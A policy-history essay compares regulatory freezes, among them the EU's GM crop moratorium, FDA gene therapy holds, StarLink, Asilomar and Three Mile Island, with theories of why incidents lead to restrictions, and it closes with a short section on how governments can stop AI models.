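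There is no good evidence that the freeze prevented any harm. The EU's scientists had already judged many of the stalled products safe, and the sweetcorn whose approval ended the freeze was the same one Novartis had submitted in 1999. American farmers grew GM maize and soybeans on a huge scale throughout those years, with no proven harm to the people who ate them. Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk write that decades of risk assessments have identified no new hazards from conventional genetic modification.

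A lack of proven harm does not show that caution was unreasonable in 1999, when the crops were new and there was much less evidence. But a pause is most useful when people use it to learn what they need to know. The governments tied this one to labelling laws and did not require an answer to any particular safety question before approvals could resume, though the extra review of the sweetcorn covered toxicity and the details of the inserted genes. That review found nothing that changed the decision.

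The new rules may have some value if a GM crop turns out to be harmful. Before approving the sweetcorn, the EU required a validated test that could detect it in food, and companies had to keep records of where it went. With these tests and records, officials could find a harmful crop and withdraw it much faster than in 1998, when American shippers mixed GM and ordinary grain. The EU could have set these requirements without stopping approvals for more than five years.

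The freeze was also supposed to restore public confidence, but it is unclear whether it did. Support for GM food recovered strongly in Britain between 1999 and 2002 but kept falling in France. Few Europeans now tell pollsters that GM food worries them, but Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk say this is partly because Europeans almost never encounter it.

Among the crops at the centre of the dispute, the evidence of a possible hazard was strongest for Bt176, a Novartis maize whose pollen was unusually toxic to monarch caterpillars. The freeze did not restrict Bt176, because the EU had already approved it. Any bans came from individual governments using a separate power.

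## Why do some incidents lead to restrictions and others to nothing?

The number of people harmed is a poor guide to whether a government will restrict something. COVID-19 had killed more than two million people by early 2021, yet the laws the US Congress passed in 2020 provided relief and did little to prevent another pandemic. After one death in a gene therapy trial, the FDA stopped all the trials at the institute responsible within about four months. Europe stopped approving GM crops even though they had no known victims.

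Scholars often trace new regulation back to a disaster. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls this a commonplace and quotes Lawrence Rothenberg's term for it, the "tragedy narrative". In this narrative, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is furious, and politicians respond with rules. But anyone who works backwards from a law will usually find a tragedy, because tragedies are common, and will miss the ones that changed nothing. A theory is more useful if it can identify in advance which events will lead to regulation. Researchers have proposed several, with mixed success.

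### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*. He described three streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream covers elections, interest groups and the national mood. When advocates join the three, a policy window opens for a short time and major change becomes possible. Kingdon thought problems often need "a little push" before officials notice them. He called such a push a focusing event, and a disaster can be one.

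This theory predicts that a disaster will lead to restrictions only if someone already has a workable proposal and the political mood favours it.

Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, wanted a definition that researchers could test. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original idea was too broad. In 1997 he had proposed that a potential focusing event has four features:

- It is sudden and fairly rare.
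- It causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls mainly on a particular place or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Birkland included the word "potential" because many disasters that fit the definition change nothing. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reviews the research since then. That research suggests that an event has more influence if it is severe, if advocates frame it effectively and if the right institutions exist. School shootings in the United States, for example, get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because the two sides compete to define the problem.

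The same review notes that a single event usually doesn't open a policy window, but repeated experience of a problem can. Gene therapy offers some support for this, since the FDA imposed its much broader hold only after the second French leukaemia case.

### The elixir deaths of 1937

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, as a liquid that would appeal to children. It dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and did not test the mixture. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn. The company did not need government approval to sell it.

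By then, a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had spent years in Congress. *Part II*, an official FDA history of the law that followed, credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through and reshaping its rules on drugs. Manufacturers would have to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, less than a year after the deaths.

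Kingdon's theory fits this case well, since the proposal was ready and Roosevelt's administration had been open to reform since 1933. We can learn more from the bill's earlier failures. To win support for it, the FDA had assembled an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. The bill still stalled, even though Roosevelt's party controlled Congress throughout.

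The bill and the political conditions stayed roughly the same, but only one of these harms led Congress to act. In a single season, the elixir killed far more people than the radium tonic did, many of them children, and investigators could trace every death to one product. Birkland's emphasis on suddenness helps explain why the tonic had less effect.

But a disaster doesn't have to be sudden to lead to restrictions. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects in the late 1950s, did its damage gradually and mostly outside the United States, and Congress still tightened the drug law in 1962. The thalidomide and elixir disasters both had a clear culprit.

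There is some doubt about how much the elixir changed the law. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a long battle between interest groups, which might have settled on a weaker law even if no one had died. The requirement to prove safety before sale is the part that most clearly came from the disaster.

### How a small harm becomes a large scare

Kingdon and Birkland concentrate on how officials respond. Other researchers asked why the public fears some hazards so much more than others.

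In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on how people judge hazards. He and his colleagues had asked volunteers to rate dozens of hazards, and two qualities explained much of the pattern in the ratings. One was dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfairly distributed. The other was unfamiliarity, the sense that it is new, invisible, delayed in its effects or poorly understood. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most, whatever the death toll. On this theory, an accident with an unfamiliar and frightening technology should lead to more restriction than a deadlier accident of a familiar kind.

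*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain how a minor event can cause a huge reaction. It compares society to a chain of amplifiers, in which scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends select and interpret information about a risk as they pass it on. Concern grows if people hear a story often, if experts dispute it, if journalists dramatise it or if it brings up powerful images. The same process can also reduce concern. At the time, Americans worried little about radon gas in their homes or driving without a seat belt, though both kill people.

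The response to an incident depends a great deal on what the incident seems to reveal, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond their families, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory may cause great concern, because people take it as a sign that nobody has the danger under control. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter rules and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide.

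The paper, published 11 years before Jesse Gelsinger died, anticipated the reaction to his death fairly well. It argued that the wider effects of an accident often depend less on deaths and injuries than on whether people can blame someone and whether they think the managers were competent. At Penn, the FDA's response became much harsher after inspectors found rule violations.

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described how fear can spread even when few people know the facts. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, combine this habit with social pressure. One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where residents discovered buried chemical waste:

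1. A few residents say that the waste is causing cancer.
2. A neighbour with no information of her own believes them, because so many people can hardly all be wrong.
3. Another neighbour has doubts but keeps quiet, for fear of seeming stupid or callous.
4. A newcomer hears only alarm and becomes alarmed too.
5. The subject is now everywhere, so examples come to mind easily and the danger seems greater still.

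Campaigners and companies can set off such a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein think this is sometimes useful, because it can force attention onto a long-neglected problem. It can also let the weaker side win, if its campaigners choose the right moment and audience.

The European campaign against GM food looks a lot like this. Small activist groups came to reach a large public, and supermarkets dropped GM ingredients one after another, which suggests that firms also feel the pressure to conform.

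The theory tends to treat public fear as a mistake. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that rules about risk also favor some contested cultural values over others, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. Their objection has some force in the GM dispute. The French farmers who opposed GM crops wanted less industrial farming, and a safety study would not have changed their minds.

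### StarLink

In September 2000 American environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink, a GM maize, in taco shells sold in shops. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use. It had declined to approve it for human food because the maize's insect-killing protein broke down slowly in digestion and might cause allergies.

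Food companies recalled about 300 products. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, gave up its approval within weeks, and the EPA later stopped approving GM crops for feed alone. Dozens of people reported allergic reactions. Government scientists tested blood from some of them and reported in June 2001 finding no sign of allergy to the protein.

For about nine months, then, Americans had an unapproved GM food on their shelves, a plausible risk to health and people who said it had made them ill. The discovery was sudden, and officials and shoppers learned of it at the same time. The technology was new and its effects were invisible. Campaigners had found the contamination and publicised it skilfully. Members of Congress had already introduced bills to require labels on GM food.

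An observer using any of these theories could therefore have expected broad restrictions on GM crops, but none followed. The authorities removed one variety and closed the loophole that had let it through, while farmers kept planting the others.

### Why Europe stopped and America did not

Europe stopped approving GM crops more than a year before the StarLink discovery in America, without a comparable incident of its own. If the incident itself mattered most, America would have been the one to stop approvals.

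Distrust is the usual alternative explanation. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) suggests that nations fear different risks partly because different examples come readily to mind, and many Europeans would have thought of mad cow disease. This may explain why the public was receptive to restrictions on GM crops, but not which governments acted, since Britain, where the disease was worst, did not call for a halt.

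Europeans were also not more cautious about everything, as Britain's milder response to the French leukaemias showed. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) describes how American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones from about 1960 to 1990, after which European rules were more often the stricter ones. A fixed difference in national character could not have caused that reversal.

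Institutions explain more of the difference between Europe and America. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins, in *Technological Revolution Meets Policy and the Market* (2003), argue that Europe's system let the governments facing the strongest opposition push the whole EU towards stricter rules. American campaigners faced a less worried public and federal agencies that no state could outvote. When officials did nothing, new crops also stayed off the market in Europe, while existing ones stayed on sale in America.

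American farmers also had more to lose from restrictions than European farmers did. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses the historian David Collingridge's dilemma that early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, many people depend on it and resist controls. By 2000 about a quarter of American maize and half of American soybeans were GM, so a general freeze would have hurt many farmers. European farmers grew hardly any GM crops, so their governments could refuse new ones with little harm to their voters.

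American policy was also more settled. *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), by Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, emphasises that the United States had decided in the 1980s, before any GM crop was on sale, to regulate these crops much like other products. Europe was still revising its law when the food scares came. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points to a theory that suits the American case. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that policy can stay the same for long periods under a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the decision. American agencies had defined a GM crop as an ordinary product, so it was natural to treat StarLink as one product in the wrong place.

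Two cases are too few to show exactly how much each factor contributed, because the institutions, the farmers' interests and the public mood all differed between them. Comparing countries within the EU helps a little, because Austria and Spain made opposite choices under the same EU law. Domestic politics seems to have decided which governments wanted to stop GM crops, and the EU's voting rules then let a few of them block new approvals across the EU.

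### COVID-19

COVID-19 is the hardest case for the idea that large harms bring preventive action. DeLeo and colleagues compared the pandemic with Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was plainly harmful but not sudden like an earthquake, since weeks passed between China's first reports and known community spread in the United States. It was also not confined to one place, and American officials knew about it before most of the public did.

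DeLeo and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 had a larger effect on *New York Times* coverage and debate in Congress than SARS, Ebola, bird flu or swine flu. Congress passed 11 related laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for economic support, testing and care, and loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none aimed to prevent a similar crisis.

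The study covers only the first months of the pandemic, while Congress was still dealing with the emergency and working largely from home. Some preventive policy came later, but not much. World Health Organization member states adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, but it has no direct means of enforcement and the United States is not taking part.

Governments imposed severe restrictions on movement, schools and businesses during the pandemic. These were meant to limit the spread of the disease, which governments could control to some extent. Governments did much less about its source, partly because nobody has settled whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory. Officials who wanted to prevent another pandemic had no product to ban, as there was with the poisoned elixir.

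### Explaining events only afterwards

The most serious weakness these theories share is that they usually identify the decisive events only after the results are known. DeLeo and colleagues accept that nobody can know beforehand how much influence an event will have. Kuran and Sunstein write that observers at the start of a cascade might well have predicted the opposite outcome. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether their framework would ever predict particular public reactions.

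Kingdon's theory has a similar problem. One can say the politics stream was missing after StarLink, but the main evidence for this is that Congress did nothing. A fair test would have to measure the political mood first, from polls, votes or campaign spending, and then wait for an event.

Specialists also disagree about what counts as a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition, while *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example. The category is of little use for forecasting if experts still disagree about whether an event belongs in it after the event has happened.

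Slovic's theory comes closest to a forecast, because researchers can survey people's fears before anything goes wrong. But it predicts what the public will want, which may not be what the government does. Slovic's American volunteers had rated DNA technology as highly unfamiliar years before StarLink, and the United States still did not freeze it. There is also some evidence that scares grow in a regular pattern. *Social amplification of risk* examined 128 hazard events and concluded that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks. That study measured social and economic effects in general, so it doesn't show how often governments respond with restrictions.

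### Conditions that recur

Four conditions keep appearing in the cases where officials acted: a clear culprit, evidence of misconduct, a proposal or legal power ready to use, and a body able to use it.

| Case | Culprit | Misconduct | Ready proposal or power | Body able to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir, 1937 | One drug | Sold untested, though no law required tests | Bill already in Congress | Congress | New drug law |
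| Gelsinger, 1999 | One trial | Broken trial rules | Clinical holds | FDA | Penn's trials and a few others stopped |
| StarLink, 2000 | One maize variety | Feed maize in human food | Existing food and pesticide laws | EPA and FDA | One variety withdrawn |
| European GM crops, 1999 | None | None by GM firms, but distrust from other scandals | Power to withhold approval | Five governments | De facto moratorium |
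| COVID-19, 2020 | Disputed | Disputed | Relief programmes | None with control over the source | Relief, little prevention |

A clear culprit seems to matter most in whether an incident leads to restrictions. The elixir, Gelsinger and StarLink cases each had one, and officials acted against it within weeks or months. Misconduct matters mainly because it suggests that the problem goes beyond a single accident, as the FDA reasoned about Penn.

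A ready proposal helps but does not guarantee action. The drug bill of the 1930s sat in Congress for years before the elixir deaths, and the bills to label GM food did not pass even after StarLink. A body able to act is closer to a requirement, since restrictions probably could not begin without one.

Europe froze approvals without an identified culprit, so these conditions do not cover every route to restriction. Five governments distrusted the technology, or faced voters who did, and they could stop approvals without proving that anything was wrong. StarLink came closer to meeting all four conditions, yet only one variety left the market. The conditions therefore better explain why officials act against a particular product than why they restrict a whole technology. Restrictions on a whole technology seem to depend more on whether the public already distrusts it, how many people depend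 on it, and whether officials can stop it simply by withholding approval.

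## What decided how long and how strict each freeze was?

The cause of a freeze does not always decide when it ends. French support for GM food was lower in 2002 than in 1999, yet the EU restarted approvals in 2004. Gene therapy looked more dangerous in early 2003 than in 1999, yet the FDA eased its broadest hold within about three months. The table compares four freezes: the FDA's hold on the gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), its 2003 hold after the French leukaemias, the fall in new gene therapy trials, and Europe's moratorium on GM crops.

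| | Penn hold | Leukaemia hold | Gene therapy chill | EU moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Gelsinger's death, then an inspection that found broken trial rules | A second leukaemia in the French trial | The death, the leukaemias and years of weak results | Public distrust and campaigning |
| Harm | One death | Two children ill, none in an American trial | One death and two leukaemias by 2003 | None proven |
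| Who acted | FDA, then Penn itself | FDA | Scientists, companies and funders, separately | Five governments, later seven, and the Commission |
| What it forbade | All eight of one institute's applications | 27 trials using retroviruses in blood stem cells, with exceptions for life-threatening illness | Nothing | New approvals; most existing ones stood |
| Exit condition | Proof of proper oversight | Updated consent forms and checks for leukaemia | None | Laws on labelling and tracing |
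| Length | Over a year, and permanent for the institute | About three months for most trials, longer for SCID | Up to nine years | Five years and seven months |

Some of these lengths depend on when one starts and stops counting. The EU approved its last GM plants before the freeze, two carnations, in October 1998, according to a chronology in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004). It had last approved new GM foods that April, so the freeze on food lasted just over six years. The WTO panel counted a little over four years. The gene therapy chill lasted until 2008 if it ended when the number of new trials passed its 1999 record, but researchers were starting almost as many trials well before then. The leukaemia hold was the shortest of the four by any of these measures.

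### The size of the harm and the breadth of the stop

Europe's moratorium lasted for years though no one was proven to have been harmed, so the size of the harm does not explain how long the freezes lasted across these cases. Comparing two later FDA holds is fairer because it doesn't mix crops with medicine.

In 2020 several participants died in a trial of a gene therapy for a rare muscle disease. The FDA imposed a hold in late June and announced on 24 December that the hold had been lifted, according to Citeline's *Audentes Set To Resume XLMTM Trial As US Hold Lifts*. In February 2021 bluebird bio paused its trials for two inherited blood disorders after safety concerns about two patients, and the FDA lifted its hold about four months later, Clinical Trials Arena reported. The leukaemia hold, which followed no illness in an American trial, lasted three months. These three holds were longer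 where the harm was greater, so harm may have a small effect on length. Penn's single death led to a longer stop than the several deaths in 2020, most likely because inspectors had found that the institute broke its own rules.

Repeated harm of the same kind seems to widen a freeze. After the first French leukaemia, the FDA put three American trials on hold. After the second, it put 27 more on hold. Joe Glorioso, president of the American Society of Gene Therapy, said a second case "really is a red flag", according to a *Washington Post* report in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003). Two cancers among 11 children treated in the same way were hard to put down to bad luck. After the third case, in 2005, the FDA suspended only three trials. By then it knew much more about which patients were at risk, so another case didn't cast doubt on the whole method.

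The Penn hold covered only one institute, but it became permanent there. A year after it began, Penn planned to drop six of the eight trials and seek permission to restart perhaps two, on brain tumours and on mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001) quotes the provost, Robert Barchi, who said that for many of the trials "the scientific rationale for doing them has passed". Barchi had an interest in making the retreat look like a scientific choice. George Martin, a biotechnology executive and former NIH scientist, suspected that Penn dropped the liver trial because of politics and medical risk, and he thought the breast and skin cancer trials were probably poorly designed.

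Few people outside Penn had a reason to fight for Penn's trials, because other researchers could carry on with similar work. The leukaemia hold stopped a whole method, so everyone who used that method wanted the FDA to lift the hold. A freeze on a whole technology may therefore attract more pressure to end it than a freeze on one institution, if enough people want the technology.

### Who could end it

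In the United States, a hold on a clinical trial ends when one agency, the FDA, is satisfied. In March 2000 the FDA gave Wilson and Penn 15 working days to explain how they would correct the violations, Seachrist reported for BioWorld. Under those terms, trials could have restarted within months.

Penn decided that meeting the terms was not worth it. An outside panel appointed by Penn's president thought the institute's scientists seemed committed to putting things right, but warned that a university running trials without a drug company's money and monitoring must spend "considerably more resources" on compliance than universities had in the past, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *External-Committee Recommendations Prompt Changes at IHGT*. Penn moved human gene therapy trials into its ordinary departments, with a central office to oversee them. A hold like this ends only if the agency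 is willing to release the trial and the sponsor is willing to do the work the agency requires.

Europe needed far more agreement, but its governments never reached it. The Commission approved Bt-11 sweetcorn, whose approval ended the freeze, by consensus among its own members, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004).

The Commission had held that tie-breaking power throughout the freeze. The number of governments that could block a vote is therefore not enough to explain how long the freeze lasted. The explanation also has to include the consequences the Commission would have faced for overruling them. Even in May 2004, after the EU had passed the laws those governments wanted, the European Greens warned the Commission's president that ending the moratorium against several countries' wishes "might be seen as an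 abuse of power", according to CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop*.

Officials also have a general reason to wait. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, argues that regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, get little credit if it goes well, and rarely answer for good things they failed to approve. This fits the Commission, but it fits the FDA less well in 2003, when the agency started to let trials resume within months even though two children had cancer. The FDA had the same reason to wait, so something else must have outweighed it.

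Foreign trade pressure is one possible factor, but it applied only in Europe, where the freeze was long. The WTO case began more than four years after the last approval. A long freeze gives exporters time to lose patience, so the complaint is better seen as a result of the freeze's length than as a cause of it. The case also continued after the freeze ended. CORDIS reported that American officials said they would press on despite the sweetcorn approval.

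### Patients, shoppers and substitutes

Patient demand is a more convincing explanation for the FDA's speed. Without treatment, babies with X-linked SCID die in their first year. A transplant from a well-matched bone marrow donor can cure them, but many have no such donor. When the FDA's advisers first met about the leukaemias, in October 2002, they judged the risk "too low to deprive desperate children of treatment", according to California Healthline's *FDA Panel Calls for Resumption of Suspended Gene Therapy Trials*.

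The second leukaemia made the advisers much more cautious. Daniel Salomon, who chaired the panel, said in February 2003 that he needed about two more years to judge the therapy's safety, California Healthline reported. Until then he could not support it "unless there is no alternative". So even the strictest advice allowed the therapy for children with no other option. The FDA's order had allowed similar exceptions from its first day, and Philip Noguchi, the agency's gene therapy chief, said he might release some trials before the advisers met if the shutdown seemed more likely to harm the patients.

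The cleanest comparison available suggests that how strict the rules were depended on what other treatments patients could have. American advisers had more faith in half-matched transplants than British advisers did, and they recommended a long hold on the X-linked SCID trials, while Britain let the London trial continue. Both countries were considering the same illness, treatment and two cancers.

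Gelsinger's trial had no such patients. It was a safety study, so nobody lost a treatment when the FDA stopped it.

European shoppers lost even less, since they could buy ordinary sweetcorn. CORDIS reported that most European consumers did not want GM food and that companies were cutting investment. In April 2004 Bayer CropScience gave up trying to grow GM maize commercially in Britain, and on 10 May Monsanto shelved its GM wheat for lack of demand. According to Times Higher Education, Syngenta did not sell its newly approved sweetcorn, and its director general, André Goig, accepted that Europe's market for such foods would "take time" to develop.

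The moratorium was mildest where Europeans needed a GM product. The European Commission noted that products from 15 GMOs were still legal as food or feed in January 2004, including the soybean that European farmers fed to their animals. The governments that invoked the safeguard clause banned varieties of maize and oilseed rape, but not the soybean. This may be a coincidence, because the EU had approved the soybean before opinion turned against GM crops. But banning it would have raised costs for farmers in any country that did so.

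### Safety findings and new laws

The leukaemia hold ended quickly partly because the FDA asked sponsors to monitor patients for leukaemia and tell them about the French cases, not to prove that retroviruses were safe. A research team could meet both requirements in a few weeks.

Europe's condition for lifting its freeze was a law, and laws take a long time to pass. If lifting it had required only a safety finding, the Commission could have sent the sweetcorn to a vote about two years earlier, when the EU's scientists finished their review. In January 2004 the Commission said it was "necessary and possible" to move ahead because clear rules were in place, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission Pushes for GMO Green Light*. On the same day it sent the sweetcorn to ministers and agreed to put a second product, a maize called NK603, before the national representatives.

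A condition that depends on legislation can also grow while people wait for the laws to pass. In 2000, the five governments temporarily added liability rules to their demands. Most of those governments still voted against the sweetcorn after the new laws passed, so the laws mainly gave the Commission a public reason to act.

Waiting for a safety finding is not always quicker than waiting for a law. The French boys fell ill almost three years after treatment, so nobody could learn within a few months whether a child treated in 2002 was safe, and the X-linked SCID trials stayed on hold for a long time as a result. The European freeze might never have ended if the seven governments that asked in 1999 for proof of no harm had controlled the outcome and meant what they signed.

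How long a freeze lasts seems to depend on whether the people who want it lifted can meet the condition for lifting it themselves. A trial sponsor can rewrite a consent form, but a seed company has to wait for legislators to pass a law, and no one can quickly rule out a cancer that takes three years to appear.

None of the four freezes had an expiry date. The closest thing to one was the Justice Department's 2005 settlement with Wilson, which barred him from sponsoring trials for five years. The limits would stay in place after that unless he had also completed training and three years of supervised research, according to Penn Almanac.

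### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists had tried a different kind of freeze in the 1970s, when they stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was hurt (Blue and Hogan, *Getting democracy wrong*, 2024). In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed putting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the hybrid might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired published a letter calling for a halt to recombinant DNA research until scientists understood the hazards better. Blue and Hogan call the result the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

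The halt had a planned exit. From 24 to 27 February 1975, about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on terms for lifting it. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes the compromise:

- Scientists would use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.
- Riskier experiments would need stronger containment.
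- Some work would stay off limits, such as experiments with genes that make toxins.

The NIH turned these terms into guidelines in 1976, about two years after the letter. The conference had taken place about seven months after the letter.

This pause covered a whole field and followed no injury, as Europe's did, but it lasted less than half as long. Ending it also depended on new rules, but the scientists who wanted to resume work wrote most of them, and one agency could adopt them without a vote in Congress. Participants feared "heavy legislation" if they failed to agree, and one called their guidelines "probably the fastest route towards the science we know", according to Harvard International Review. Outside pressure apparently did shorten this freeze, because the people who could end it wanted to avoid legislation.

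The speed had a drawback. Berg credited the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Blue and Hogan object that this focus left the public to accept the experts' conclusions and kept wider questions about who profits and who decides off the agenda. Those questions came back with GM food. At a reunion workshop about 25 years later, the participants, many of whom had organised the original conferences, agreed that the Asilomar approach no longer suited the subject, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had made it hard to trust scientists to regulate themselves. A pause can probably end as quickly as Asilomar's only while the dispute is still mainly about safety, and Europe's dispute in 1999 was not mainly about safety.

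### Three Mile Island

People often cite nuclear power as a technology that an accident stopped for a generation. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Hardly any radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance. Conflicting official statements added to the alarm, as did *The China Syndrome*, a film released 12 days earlier about a similar accident and a cover-up.

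The government did not ban new reactors. A presidential commission's report led to major reforms at the regulator, covering operator training, emergency planning and the design of control systems for human use. The industry also set up its own inspection body. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984. According to The Option Space, regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012, 33 years after the accident.

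Three Mile Island does not explain all of this, because reactor orders were already falling before 1979. AI Impacts dates the trouble to about 1970, when stricter rules and public opposition began to raise costs and reduce building. It claims that American safety oversight has made nuclear plants ten times more expensive to build. That seems a lot to attribute to safety rules alone, since electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. But the timing is hard to dispute, and it suggests that the accident hit an industry already in decline. By contrast, new gene therapy trials had reached a record in the year Gelsinger died.

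AI Impacts also offers a good explanation for why the slump lasted so long. In the early years, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. When utilities build few plants, the doublings stop and costs stay high, so utilities order even fewer plants. Engineers also lose the chance to try out new designs on a small scale. Utilities could also use coal and gas instead.

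Gene therapy avoided this problem because researchers could improve it without selling it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009) described a field that had "shriveled and retrenched" and had only recently begun to report some success. By then Wilson's laboratory was doing the basic test-tube and animal studies that he said researchers should have done a decade earlier. Such work produced the better viral carriers that later treatments used. A chill probably lasts longer if a technology can improve only through wide use.

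### The factors that survive

Two factors explain most of the differences in how long and how strict official stops were. Strictness is best explained by whether identifiable people would lose something they could not easily replace. This accounts for the exceptions in the leukaemia hold and the difference between Britain and the United States, and it fits Europe's tolerance of GM soybeans. Length, including the quick end of the recombinant DNA pause, is best explained by whether people who wanted the freeze to end could meet its exit condition themselves.

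The number of bodies that must agree also matters, but less than it first appears. Europe's voting rules made a freeze easy to start and hard to vote down, yet the Commission could have ended it alone at any time, though doing so would have hurt it politically. The size of the harm has at most a weak effect on how long a freeze lasts, although repeated harm of one kind makes the freeze broader. A freeze's breadth has no consistent effect on its length. Trade pressure came too late in Europe to explain much, though a credible trade threat can help if it affects the people who can lift the freeze.

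Chills are different because nobody can lift them. Their length seems to depend on how useful the technology is, what can replace it, and whether anyone can keep improving it in the meantime. The evidence for this comes from two cases, and in both the technology already had serious problems when the accident happened.

### Few cases, and all of them froze

These conclusions rest on thin evidence. Even if each of the seven factors were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 128 ways, and the table has only four cases, so many different explanations would fit all four perfectly.

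The factors also vary together. Europe's moratorium lasted much longer than the leukaemia hold, but the two also differed in the harm, the exit condition, the number of governments involved, the demand for the product and the substitutes for it, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. Comparisons within one field, such as the 27 trials against the SCID trials under the same FDA, are more useful, so they are the main evidence here.

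A bigger problem is that all four cases are in the table because a freeze occurred, and people remember them partly because they were long or dramatic. Few people write about a hold that ends in six weeks. When Hanna and colleagues examined a database of 2,335 gene therapy trials, updated in early 2016, it listed only seven as on clinical hold. That count cannot show whether holds are rare or just short, but it suggests that the famous ones are a poor sample. If so, the table probably overstates how long a typical freeze lasts. The table also cannot show how often accidents lead to freezes, because it leaves out the accidents that did not.

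The Option Space used a better method, choosing its historical cases partly because they differed in how much international cooperation followed. It can therefore compare Chernobyl, after which governments agreed two binding conventions within five months, with Fukushima, which had the same top rating on the international accident scale but led only to a non-binding plan. But it favoured well-documented cases that writers on AI policy often mention, so it has the same bias towards famous events. It also measures treaties, which governments can agree without stopping any reactor.

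Even the comparison between Britain and the United States is hard to interpret, because British regulators may have trusted their own doctors' record as much as they distrusted half-matched transplants. By March 2003 the London team had treated five boys, and none had shown signs of leukaemia, according to Progress Educational Trust.

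## How far does AI resemble gene therapy or GM crops?

A government can stop an AI model that one company runs on its own computers about as easily as the FDA can stop a drug trial. But if the company has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back. Far more people use AI than used gene therapy or GM crops when their freezes began, so the public would lose much more from a general halt.

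Differences like these lead some critics to reject comparisons between AI and older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It concludes that a comparison can help even when the policies do not transfer, because learning why a policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

### Who can stop an AI model today

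A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. No American law requires a company to get permission before releasing one. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they share it with trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The FDA also has 30 days to examine a planned gene therapy trial, but it can forbid it.

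Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and told the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). American maize exporters had lost most of their European trade because of a similar sorting problem.

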